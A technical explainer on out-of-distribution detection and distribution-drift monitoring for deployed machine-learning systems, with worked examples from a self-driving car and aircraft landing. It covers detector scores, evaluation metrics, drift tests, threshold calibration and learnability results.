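# Out-of-distribution detection in deployed AI systems: sensitivity to shift and stability of behaviour

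## What a shift monitor does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that do not come from the same probability distribution as its training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution. The task matters because neural networks tend to perform well on familiar inputs but also give confident answers on unfamiliar ones. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a medical diagnostic model that cannot detect OOD inputs will misjudge diseases absent from its training data. The same concern applies to self-driving cars, aircraft landing aids and fraud checks on payments.

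Engineers add a monitor to detect shifts in a model's inputs. An OOD detector scores each input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold, while a drift monitor compares a batch or stream of recent inputs with reference data. Either kind can miss a change, letting the model fail silently, or react to a harmless one, making the system stop, hand over to a person or raise alarms without cause. Sensitivity is how readily a monitor responds to a change, and the detection rate is the share of true shifts it flags. Stability is how little the scores, the alarms or the system's behaviour change when nothing that matters has changed. Raising sensitivity usually reduces stability somewhat.

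### From an input to a fallback

A car might have a camera and a classifier trained on daytime photographs of cars, trucks and pedestrians. For each new frame, the classifier outputs a label, such as "pedestrian", and an OOD detector computes a single number, the score. The detector can compute the score from the frame itself, the network's internal activations or its outputs (the classifier's top probability is one of the simplest choices). It then compares the score with a threshold. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) uses high scores for normal images, so an image counts as OOD when its score falls below the threshold. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses high scores for abnormal inputs. The two conventions are equivalent, and the examples below use the second.

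Engineers can set the threshold using only in-distribution data. They run the detector on inputs held back from training and place the threshold at, for instance, the 95th percentile of the scores. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, as long as in-distribution inputs in deployment resemble the held-back ones. Engineers still don't know at this point how many OOD inputs the detector will catch.

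A score over the threshold raises an alarm, and the system then needs a fallback: it can abstain, stop, ask a person or switch to a simpler controller. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, had in mind human intervention or "a more conservative fallback policy". Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a simple controller without machine learning is hard to design for a vehicle that depends on cameras. The usual substitutes are a human driver, which can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and emergency braking, which may be unsafe on a highway. They also observe that most monitoring studies end at the alarm and never investigate the action that follows, which means that false alarms in those studies have no practical consequences.

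One link in this chain can be steady while another is unsteady. The score is stable if recompressing the frame, or moving it by a pixel, barely changes the number. Suppose the threshold is 1.64 and successive frames of the same street score 1.60, 1.67, 1.62 and 1.66. The score has hardly moved, yet the alarm goes on and off, and if each alarm briefly applies the brakes, the car jerks along. This rapid switching between normal operation and fallback while a score hovers near its threshold is called chattering. One remedy is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to raise an alarm and a lower one to clear it. The alarm that began at 1.67 would then stay on until the score fell below, say, 1.2. Waiting for several high scores in a row would also reduce chattering, but it would lengthen the detection delay, the time from the start of a shift to the alarm.

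The consequences of chattering and false alarms depend on the fallback. If an alarm only saves the frame for later labelling and retraining, chattering wastes some storage. If it triggers an emergency stop, a single false alarm at motorway speed is serious, even if the alarm is otherwise steady.

### Covariate, semantic and harmful shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, $P_{train}(x) \neq P_{test}(x)$, while the relation between an input and its correct label, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. For example, the camera's frames get darker at dusk, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian. In semantic shift, inputs belong to classes the model was never trained on, such as a bicycle, which fits none of the classifier's three labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses a similar driving example and treats the two shifts as independent axes,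 so an input such as a bicycle at night can shift along both.

The distinction between covariate and semantic shift is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Yang and colleagues consider a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a picture of a cat. If the network has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles, the cat is only an unusual animal, and the shift looks covariate. Terminology also varies, as Ferreira and colleagues reserve "semantic shift" for familiar classes with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the training photographs were taken in summer, and use "novelty" for new classes. Under the definitions above, the winter coats are covariate shift.

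A shift is harmful if it lowers performance, which is not part of the definition of either covariate or semantic shift. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of frames by day, 95% at dusk and 80% in fog. Dusk and fog are both covariate shifts, but only fog is harmful. Semantic shift always lowers accuracy, since no available answer is correct, but the car may still behave well. For example, it still gives room to a bicycle it has labelled "pedestrian".

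Where harm begins is partly a decision. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, leave it to the operator. They write $R_0$ for the expected loss under nominal conditions and $\bar{R}_t$ for the average expected loss over the first $t$ batches after deployment, and call a shift harmful once

$$\bar{R}_t > R_0 + \epsilon_{tol},$$

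where $\epsilon_{tol}$ is the deterioration the operator will tolerate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, draws the line by measurement error. With 1,280 samples, an accuracy drop of less than about 4.8 percentage points is indistinguishable from sampling noise under a standard bound, so the study labels the shift benign and counts an alarm on it as false. That is a workable convention, with a catch. The bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many samples would put the line near 1.5 points, and some benign shifts would turn harmful although nothing in the world had changed.

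### Three things a monitor may be meant to find

A false alarm is an alarm on an ordinary input, or on a change the monitor was not meant to flag. The number of false alarms therefore depends on the monitor's target, meaning what it is supposed to detect. The literature uses at least three targets: new classes, any change of distribution, and wrong predictions. The verdicts for the car under each target are as follows.

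| Frame and model output | Target: new classes | Target: any change | Target: wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at noon, "pedestrian" | accept | accept | accept |
| Pedestrian at noon, "truck" | accept | accept | flag |
| Pedestrian at night, "pedestrian" | accept | flag | accept |
| Pedestrian at night, "truck" | accept | flag | flag |
| Bicycle at noon, "pedestrian" | flag | flag | flag |

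Only the top and bottom rows are uncontroversial. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that known classes under covariate shift should count as in-distribution, because a good model ought to generalise to them. By that standard, a detector that fires on every night-time pedestrian is faulty. The same detector works as intended if its purpose is to detect when the car has left the conditions its developers tested.

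An experiment on aircraft landing shows how much the targets can differ. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a small object detector to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. The detector made an error in about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images, which covered 79 runways absent from training. Before the detector runs, their OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. A separate error monitor compares the detector's internal features with those it produced for correct detections.

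They scored both with three quantities from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), simplified to counts of images. Safety gain is the share of all images on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects.

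The OOD monitor had a safety gain of 4.1% and an availability cost of 15.0%, so it rejected 19.1% of images. About 21% of the rejected images were errors, compared with 20% of all images, so rejecting images at random would have done almost as well. The error monitor had nearly the same safety gain, 4.0%, with an availability cost of 6.6%, so about 38% of its rejections were errors.

The comparison changes when the images are noisy. Under mild Gaussian noise, the model was still right on 68% of images, but the OOD monitor rejected practically all the images. Under severe noise, the OOD monitor again rejected everything, which was mostly justified because the model was wrong on 82% of images. The error monitor caught only about one in seventeen of those errors. The OOD monitor detected changed images very well in both cases. Dario and colleagues find the heavy rejection acceptable because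 such corruptions are rare in practice. But when they ran both monitors with a third, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach, the combination caught about half the errors on the ordinary test set and rejected correct predictions on 31% of all images. They judge that level of availability insufficient for safety-critical use.

### AUROC, FPR95 and a worked example

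Most detector papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, rather than availability or hazard. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more abnormal score than a random in-distribution one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, it makes detectors easy to compare but doesn't show how a detector performs at the threshold an operator must choose.

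FPR95 describes one such threshold. Set it so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass; FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that also pass, so lower is better. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same improvement. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested their detector, ODIN, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with cropped images from another collection as the OOD inputs. Compared with the earlier baseline, AUROC rose from 92.9% to 94.2%, which looks like very little. FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4%. (They tuned ODIN on 1,000 held-out images from the same OOD collection, a luxury that a deployed system lacks.)

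In an idealised case, scores for ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and OOD scores follow N(2,1). The difference between a random OOD score and a random ordinary one then has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is respectable by the standards of the field. At a threshold of 1.64, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector catches about 64% of OOD inputs, so FPR95 is about 36%. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% raises the threshold to 2.33 and lowers detection to 37%.

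Some papers use the label FPR95 for the reverse quantity. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of *anomalies*, and report the share of ordinary inputs that raise false alarms. Hendrycks and colleagues, *What Information Matters?* (2026) and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) define it this way. Liang and colleagues, Cai and colleagues and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) instead report the share of OOD inputs accepted. The class a paper calls "positive" usually indicates which definition it uses, but not always. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD samples as positive but sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution data.

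In the example above, both conventions give 36% because the two score distributions have the same shape. If the OOD scores had a standard deviation of 2, the share of OOD inputs accepted would be 43%. Under the reverse convention, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs would flag 90% of ordinary inputs. The reverse convention is also harder to use in practice, because its threshold depends on the scores of anomalies that an operator has not yet seen.

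### Rare events

None of these figures reflects how often OOD inputs occur. Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector in the first example, which has an AUROC of 0.92, runs at its 5% setting. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector catches 64 of them. The other 99,900 produce 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of alarms are true. At the 1% setting, this proportion rises to 3.6%, but the detector misses 63 of the 100 OOD inputs. For half of all alarms to be true, the threshold would have to rise to about 4.2, where the detector catches roughly 1.5% of OOD inputs.

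Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain so many anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD example for every five ordinary ones. At that ratio, 72% of the same detector's alarms are true at the same 5% setting. They also report AUPR, the area under a curve of precision (the share of alarms that are true) against detection rate. AUPR depends on the mix of inputs in the test set, so Cai and colleagues report it separately for each proportion of OOD inputs. An engineer estimating the number of alarms per day has to supply the rate of OOD inputs in service, which is often the least certain number in the calculation.

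### Single inputs and batches

A drift monitor compares a whole batch of inputs with reference data, so it is sensitive to different changes than a detector that scores one input at a time. Suppose a film of dirt on the lens raises every score by half a standard deviation. A single-input detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 13% of the dirty frames. The average of 100 independent scores varies much less than one score does, so the same shift moves it by five of its own standard deviations. A test on that average, also with a 5% false-alarm rate, detects the dirt more than 99.9% of the time. The single-input detector is better at catching one bicycle among 100 ordinary frames. It still has a 64% chance of flagging the bicycle, while the test on the average raises an alarm about 7% of the time, compared with 5% when there is no bicycle. The drift monitor also can't raise an alarm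 until the batch is complete, when the car has already acted on every frame in it.

Batches suit questions about slow change, such as whether a hospital's patients or a company's customers have changed since the developers trained the model. Operators could test the model directly by comparing its predictions with outcomes, but outcomes may come late or never. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives the example of healthcare, where labels are expensive and may not exist yet if the model predicts events far in the future. Many operators therefore track the inputs alone. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. The same shift may also come from a real change in the population, in which case an operator would retrain the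 model, or from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the data, which the operator would repair instead.

Zhang and colleagues use a small number of true labels in each batch to monitor the loss itself. Unlike the detector papers, they define the false-alarm probability as the chance that the monitor *ever* raises an alarm while the average loss stays within tolerance, over the whole period of operation. Limiting this probability to 5% is far stricter than allowing a 5% rate per input. Their definition of harm also delays detection, because $\bar{R}_t$ averages over everything since deployment. If a model runs normally for 100 batches and its expected loss then jumps by 0.2, with a tolerance of 0.05, the average does not exceed the tolerance until the 34th bad batch, even for a monitor that knows the loss exactly.

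## How detectors and drift tests are computed

Most OOD detectors in current use are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from an already trained classifier without changing it. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) gives a practical reason for this, which is that the best classifiers start from models pretrained on very large datasets, some of them private, and adjusting that training is usually not feasible. Lu and colleagues put methods that alter the training in a separate group and detectors built on large pretrained models in a third. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of the same network. Seven of the detectors mainly use the classifier's outputs, four use the layer just before them, seven use both, and three use earlier layers or gradients. No single detector was best for every version.

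The formulas need a little notation. An image classifier turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$. ResNet-50, the network in that comparison, has 2,048 of them. The last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights to give one number per class, the logit $f_i(x)$. The softmax function then converts the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

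As before, high scores mean abnormal inputs.

### Softmax and energy

The oldest of these scores is the negative of the largest class probability, $-\max_i p_i(x)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that the probability is a poor measure of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because detection depends only on how the inputs are ranked, and real digits usually received even higher confidence.

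The energy score uses the same logits differently. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, with its temperature parameter at 1, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}.$$

The two scores can disagree, as three frames from the car with three classes illustrate.

| Frame | Logits (car, truck, pedestrian) | Largest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
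| A | 9, 8, 2 | 0.73 | −9.31 |
| B | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | −4.04 |
| C | 9, 5, 5 | 0.96 | −9.04 |

Frame A is the most abnormal by the softmax score, since its largest probability is the lowest, while B is the most abnormal by energy. Frame A might show a pickup, with strong evidence for both "car" and "truck". Frame B has weak evidence for "car" and none for anything else, as might happen with a bicycle. Frame C is B with 5 added to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and lowers the energy by exactly 5. In general, the log of the largest probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, so the softmax score discards the overall level of the logits. The softmax score is better here for a monitor meant to catch wrong predictions, and energy is better for one meant to catch new classes.

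Liu and colleagues show a case where softmax fails to separate a familiar image from an unfamiliar one. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 test image a softmax score of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They argue that energy reflects how common an input is in the training data, because training lowers the energy of training images. The training loss supports this only in part. Adding a constant to all the logits of a training image lowers its energy by that constant but leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss alone doesn't determine how low the energy of a familiar image should be. The evidence that familiar images tend to have low energy is mostly empirical, and there are exceptions. Energy beat softmax on average across the six OOD datasets they tested, but had a lower AUROC on two of them.

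Both scores miss an unfamiliar input that produces one large logit, such as a cyclist whose upright body strongly activates the "pedestrian" class. They add almost no computation, since the classifier already computes the logits.

Models such as CLIP, which map images and short texts into a common space, can provide a related score without training on the operator's images. The detector converts each class name into a text prompt and measures how similar the image is to each prompt. If the image resembles none of the prompts, the detector treats it as OOD. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) credits this idea to MCM, a 2022 method.

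### Distances between features

A second family ignores the logits and asks how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Mahalanobis score. It requires the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features spread around their class averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

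$$s(x) = \min_c \, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for less in directions where ordinary features vary a lot. Suppose there is one class, centred at zero, with two uncorrelated features whose standard deviations are 3 and 1. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are equally far from the centre in the ordinary sense, but their scores are 1 and 9. (The original method also perturbed the input slightly and combined several layers. According to Müller and Hein, researchers have since settled on the last layer of features alone.)

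All classes share one covariance matrix partly because there is too little data to estimate one for each class. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that a class with fewer training samples than features doesn't have enough data for a usable matrix of its own. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1,200 photographs per class, fewer than ResNet-50's 2,048 features. Pooling the classes solves the problem but requires assuming that they all have the same covariance.

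Müller and Hein found that this assumption fails badly for some networks. Feature vectors varied much more in length, both between and within classes, than the method's bell-shaped model allows. Inputs with short vectors received small distances whether they were familiar or not. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so the detector may accept a frame from a camera with a covered lens. Dividing every vector by its length before fitting the averages and the covariance consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

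Nearest-neighbour distance avoids the assumption about shape. In the method of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, the detector stores the feature vectors of the training images, each divided by its length. It does the same to a new image's vector, giving $z^*$, sorts the stored vectors by distance from it and returns the distance to the $k$-th:

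$$s(x) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

They used $k = 50$ for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet. Dividing by the length was again essential, because FPR95 on ImageNet was close to 100% without it. In their networks, familiar images had longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, which left the familiar images far apart from each other. Müller and Hein show that this pattern does not hold in general.

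Neither distance can reveal a difference that the features don't encode. A network trained to separate cars, trucks and pedestrians may not keep the details that distinguish a bicycle from a pedestrian, because that task doesn't require them. Features may also encode accidental correlations in the training data. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that these correlations weaken detection. For example, if nearly all the training trucks were on motorways, the detector could score an unfamiliar vehicle on a motorway as in-distribution.

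Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis detectors need more time and memory than softmax, but the amounts are still modest. On ImageNet, Sun, Ming and colleagues measured 7.04 milliseconds per image for softmax or energy, 10.31 for nearest neighbours and 35.83 for Mahalanobis. The nearest-neighbour method stores 1.2 million vectors of 2,048 numbers, which take about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with about 25 megabytes for the Mahalanobis averages and matrix. When they kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced $k$ to 10, the nearest-neighbour time fell to 7.04 milliseconds and detection was almost as accurate.

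### Clipping activations

Some detectors change the features before computing an ordinary score. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed that unfamiliar images tend to produce a few very large feature values, which inflate the logits and make the energy misleadingly low. ReAct replaces each feature $h$ with $\min(h, c)$, recomputes the logits and computes the energy from them.

Suppose, for example, that a network has three features and one class, whose logit is the sum of the features. A familiar image has features 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2, and an unfamiliar one has 0.5, 0.8 and 6.0. Their logits are 3.1 and 7.3, so the unfamiliar image appears more normal by its energy score. Clipping the features at $c = 1$ changes the logits to 2.9 and 2.3, so the familiar image now appears more normal.

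The user sets the clipping threshold $c$ from in-distribution data, usually at the 90th percentile of feature values. On ImageNet, FPR95 was 58% without clipping, 31% with $c$ at the 90th percentile and 75% at the 65th, where clipping removes too much of the ordinary signal. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered classification accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%. A system can avoid this loss by using the clipped features for detection and the original ones for the label, which takes one more pass through the last layer.

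ReAct's clipping helps only when unfamiliar inputs produce unusually large features, which depends partly on how engineers trained the network. Krumpl and colleagues found that ReAct and a related method, SCALE, lost the most performance on networks trained with modern recipes that raise accuracy. Some of these recipes blend pairs of training images, which compresses the features and increases the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. So an engineer who updates a classifier can't assume the old detector will still work, even if the new classifier is more accurate.

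### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as an extra term in the training loss. The classifier sees its usual labelled images $(x, y)$ and also images $x'$ from an auxiliary collection that contains none of its classes. For the auxiliary images, the target is an equal probability for every class:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i(x')\right].$$

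With three classes, the second bracket reaches its minimum of log 3, or 1.10, when each probability is one third. An auxiliary image with the same logits as frame B, where "car" has a probability of 0.96, would contribute 2.70, so training pushes those logits closer together. At run time the detector is still the softmax score and takes no more computation than before.

Their auxiliary data for small photographs was a collection of 80 million web images, minus any also in the training set. They used $\lambda = 0.5$ for images and 1.0 for text, chosen to have a negligible effect on classification accuracy, and fine-tuned image classifiers for ten passes over the data. The benefit extended to some quite different inputs. For example, a classifier of house numbers became better at flagging emojis and letters after exposure to natural photographs. Images distorted with noise did not work as auxiliary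 data, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

Liu and colleagues' version for energy penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and auxiliary images whose energy is below another. When no suitable auxiliary data exists, other methods generate artificial outliers. VOS, for example, samples them from sparse regions of the feature space, according to Lu and colleagues. All these methods require access to the network's weights and time for further training, and none guarantees detection of outliers unlike the auxiliary or artificial ones.

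### Population stability index and Kolmogorov–Smirnov

The simplest drift tests look at a single quantity, such as the brightness of each frame.

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones. It divides the quantity's range into bins and compares the share of the reference data in each bin, $e_i$, with the share of the new batch, $a_i$:

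$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\log\frac{a_i}{e_i}.$$

Suppose four brightness bins, from dark to bright, each hold 25% of the reference frames, and a new batch has shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The PSI is then 0.23. Under a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a major change, so this batch falls in between. The brightest bin alone contributes 0.14, because the logarithm gives weight to bins that have nearly emptied.

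PSI takes very little compute because it needs only a count per bin. It misses any movement within a bin, and it becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one sample, so users usually add a small constant to each bin. The fixed cut-offs also don't adjust for sample size. When nothing has changed, the expected PSI is roughly $(B-1)(1/n + 1/m)$ for $B$ bins and samples of size $n$ and $m$. With ten bins and 100 frames in each sample, that is 0.18, so chance alone will often raise PSI above the 0.1 cut-off.

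The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. It takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, meaning the share of values at or below each point:

$$\mathrm{KS} = \sup_x \lvert F(x) - F_{ref}(x) \rvert.$$

In the brightness example, 70% of new frames fall in the two darker bins, compared with 50% before, so the gap is at least 0.20. Unlike PSI's rule of thumb, the test accounts for sample size. A gap of 0.20 is significant at the 5% level with 100 frames in each sample, where the cut-off is about 0.19, but not with 50, where it is about 0.27.

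DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, the documentation of a software library for checking datasets, states that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test responds best to changes in the bulk of a distribution. The test is weak on rare extremes because, if 2% of frames change, the gap between the cumulative distributions cannot exceed 0.02, however extreme the change. Detecting a gap that small takes about 9,200 frames in each sample. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the tails, but DataEval warns that it may also react to noise in the tails that doesn't affect the model.

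The calculation takes little compute because it only requires sorting. With many features, though, the operator has to run one test per feature and make each test stricter. Applying the Bonferroni correction to 2,048 features reduces a 5% significance level to 0.0024% per test, which makes a moderate shift in a single feature hard to detect.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and the domain classifier

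Tests on single features can miss a change that affects only how features relate to each other. Suppose a car has two sensors that each read +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the reference data the readings are independent, but after a fault both sensors always give the same reading. Each sensor still reads +1 half the time, so PSI and KS, applied to each sensor separately, do not detect the change.

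Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. Gretton and colleagues set out the test in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012). It uses a similarity function, typically $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are two reference inputs and $y$ and $y'$ two new ones, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

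The test statistic is zero when old and new inputs resemble each other as much as inputs within each group do. To judge significance, the test pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one.

In the sensor example with $\sigma = 1.4$, MMD² is 0.10. With this similarity function, MMD can in principle detect any difference between distributions, but the width $\sigma$ determines which differences it can detect in a finite sample. If $\sigma$ is ten times larger, MMD² for the same fault falls to about 0.00003, while the sampling noise shrinks much less, so the test would probably miss the fault. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the sample size and is about two million for two samples of 1,000 inputs.

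For the domain classifier test, the operator labels reference inputs 0 and new inputs 1, trains a classifier to separate them and measures its AUROC on held-out inputs. A value near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. In the sensor example, the best possible classifier would treat unequal readings as old and equal readings as probably new, with an AUROC of 0.75. A linear classifier would stay at 0.5, because neither sensor's average has changed. The test therefore misses any shift its classifier can't learn. It can also detect irrelevant differences, such as a date stamp in the corner of each new frame, which would give an AUROC of 1. DataEval trains several decision-tree classifiers on different portions of the data for every batch, so in many settings this test needs the most computation of the four.

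All four tests use only the inputs. DataEval also offers a test on the model's uncertainty, measured as the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ of its class probabilities. This test does not detect a change in lighting that leaves the predictions as confident as before, or a shift that makes the model confidently wrong.

### Setting the threshold

An OOD detector's threshold is usually a percentile of its scores on held-out in-distribution inputs. For nearest-neighbour distances, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold at the $n(1-\alpha)$-th smallest distance, where $n$ is the number of reference inputs and $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 inputs and a 5% rate, that is the 9,500th smallest. If the detector also searches the reference inputs for neighbours, each one has to be left out of its own search, or its nearest neighbour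 will be itself at distance zero.

The threshold is only an estimate. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the true rate will usually be between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 100 inputs, it could be from about 1% to 9%. A target of 0.1% is hardly possible with 1,000 inputs, since the threshold would depend on the one or two highest scores.

More data of the same kind reduces this error but does not correct for unrepresentative data. Suppose an engineer calibrates only on daytime frames, whose scores follow N(0,1), and sets the threshold at 1.64. Night frames are harmless but score higher, following N(1,1), so the detector flags 26% of them. If 30% of driving is at night, the overall false-alarm rate is 11% instead of the intended 5%. Adding night frames in the right proportion raises the threshold to about 2.13 and restores the 5% average, but the detector still flags 13%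 of night frames and under 2% of day frames. The higher threshold also makes the detector miss more unfamiliar objects. If bicycles score N(2,1), the detection rate drops from 64% to 45%.

Calibration data can also be too broad. If 3% of the held-out frames contain bicycles that nobody noticed, the threshold rises from 1.64 to about 1.83 and the detector catches 57% of bicycles rather than 64%. The false-alarm rate is slightly lower than planned, so the operator has no obvious sign of the problem.

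Many detectors have other settings, such as $k$ or ReAct's clipping level, and choosing these often requires examples of OOD inputs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier papers for tuning such settings on the test data, which makes the results too optimistic. Their benchmark of detectors, *OpenOOD v1.5*, uses separate OOD images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test. For ImageNet, however, the tuning images come from the same collection as one of the three easier test sets.

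Drift tests have a different calibration problem, because large batches make them sensitive to tiny changes. In a test on the mean of one score, a shift of 0.016 standard deviations is significant at the 5% level if the batch has 10,000 frames. DataEval's test uses reconstruction error, which measures how badly a compression model reproduces each image. When computing significance, it treats any batch larger than 75 images as if it had 75, so the mean has to move by about 0.2 standard deviations to raise an alarm.

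The usual significance levels also assume that the inputs are independent samples. A batch of 1,000 consecutive video frames covers only 40 seconds at 25 frames per second and may show a single street. It will look very different from a year of reference driving, even though the car's environment has not changed. One remedy, which DataEval supports for some of its tests, is to divide the reference data into chunks like those the monitor will process and base the threshold on how much those chunks vary. The chunks still have to cover the conditions of deployment. If the reference year had no snow, the threshold will not account for how much an ordinary snowy street differs.

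## What can be proved about detection, delay and switching

A percentile threshold does not guarantee that a detector will catch unfamiliar inputs. Learning theory gives some conditions under which familiar data can provide that guarantee. Statisticians have worked out how quickly a detector can find a change in a stream of scores at a given false alarm rate, and control theorists have shown how often a system can switch between modes and remain stable. Each of these results depends on assumptions that a deployed system may violate.

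### Learning from familiar data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study a learner that receives $n$ labelled inputs from the in-distribution and no OOD inputs. The learner chooses a rule $h$, which either assigns an input to a known class or rejects it. If a share $\pi$ of the inputs in use is OOD, the risk of the rule is

$$R(h) = (1-\pi)R_{in}(h) + \pi R_{out}(h).$$

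Here $R_{in}$ is the expected loss on ordinary inputs, from false alarms and wrong labels, and $R_{out}$ is the expected loss from accepting OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's average risk approaches the lowest risk of any available rule as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration. The algorithm can still make errors, as long as it does nearly as well as the rule someone would choose with full knowledge of both distributions.

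Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable if every pair of in-distribution and out-of-distribution distributions is allowed. The result holds for any set of rules in which at least two disagree about what to reject.

The main obstacle is overlap, meaning that some inputs could come from either distribution. Suppose each input is a single number, with ordinary inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2 and OOD inputs between 1 and 3. Numbers between 1 and 2 are ambiguous. If 10% of inputs are OOD, accepting the ambiguous numbers gives a risk of 0.05 and rejecting them gives 0.45. If 90% are OOD, the two figures swap. The training data look the same in both cases, so the learner has to choose the same rule for both, and that rule will be far from the best in at least one. Overlap makes some errors unavoidable, but it prevents learning because the best rule depends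 on $\pi$, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, which the learner can't determine from the training data.

AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, but a separate impossibility theorem applies to it. Suppose half the ordinary inputs equal $a$ and half equal $b$, while the OOD inputs are either all $a$ or all $b$. Ranking $a$ as more abnormal gives the best possible AUROC, 0.75, in the first case but only 0.25 in the second. Nothing in the training data indicates which case applies.

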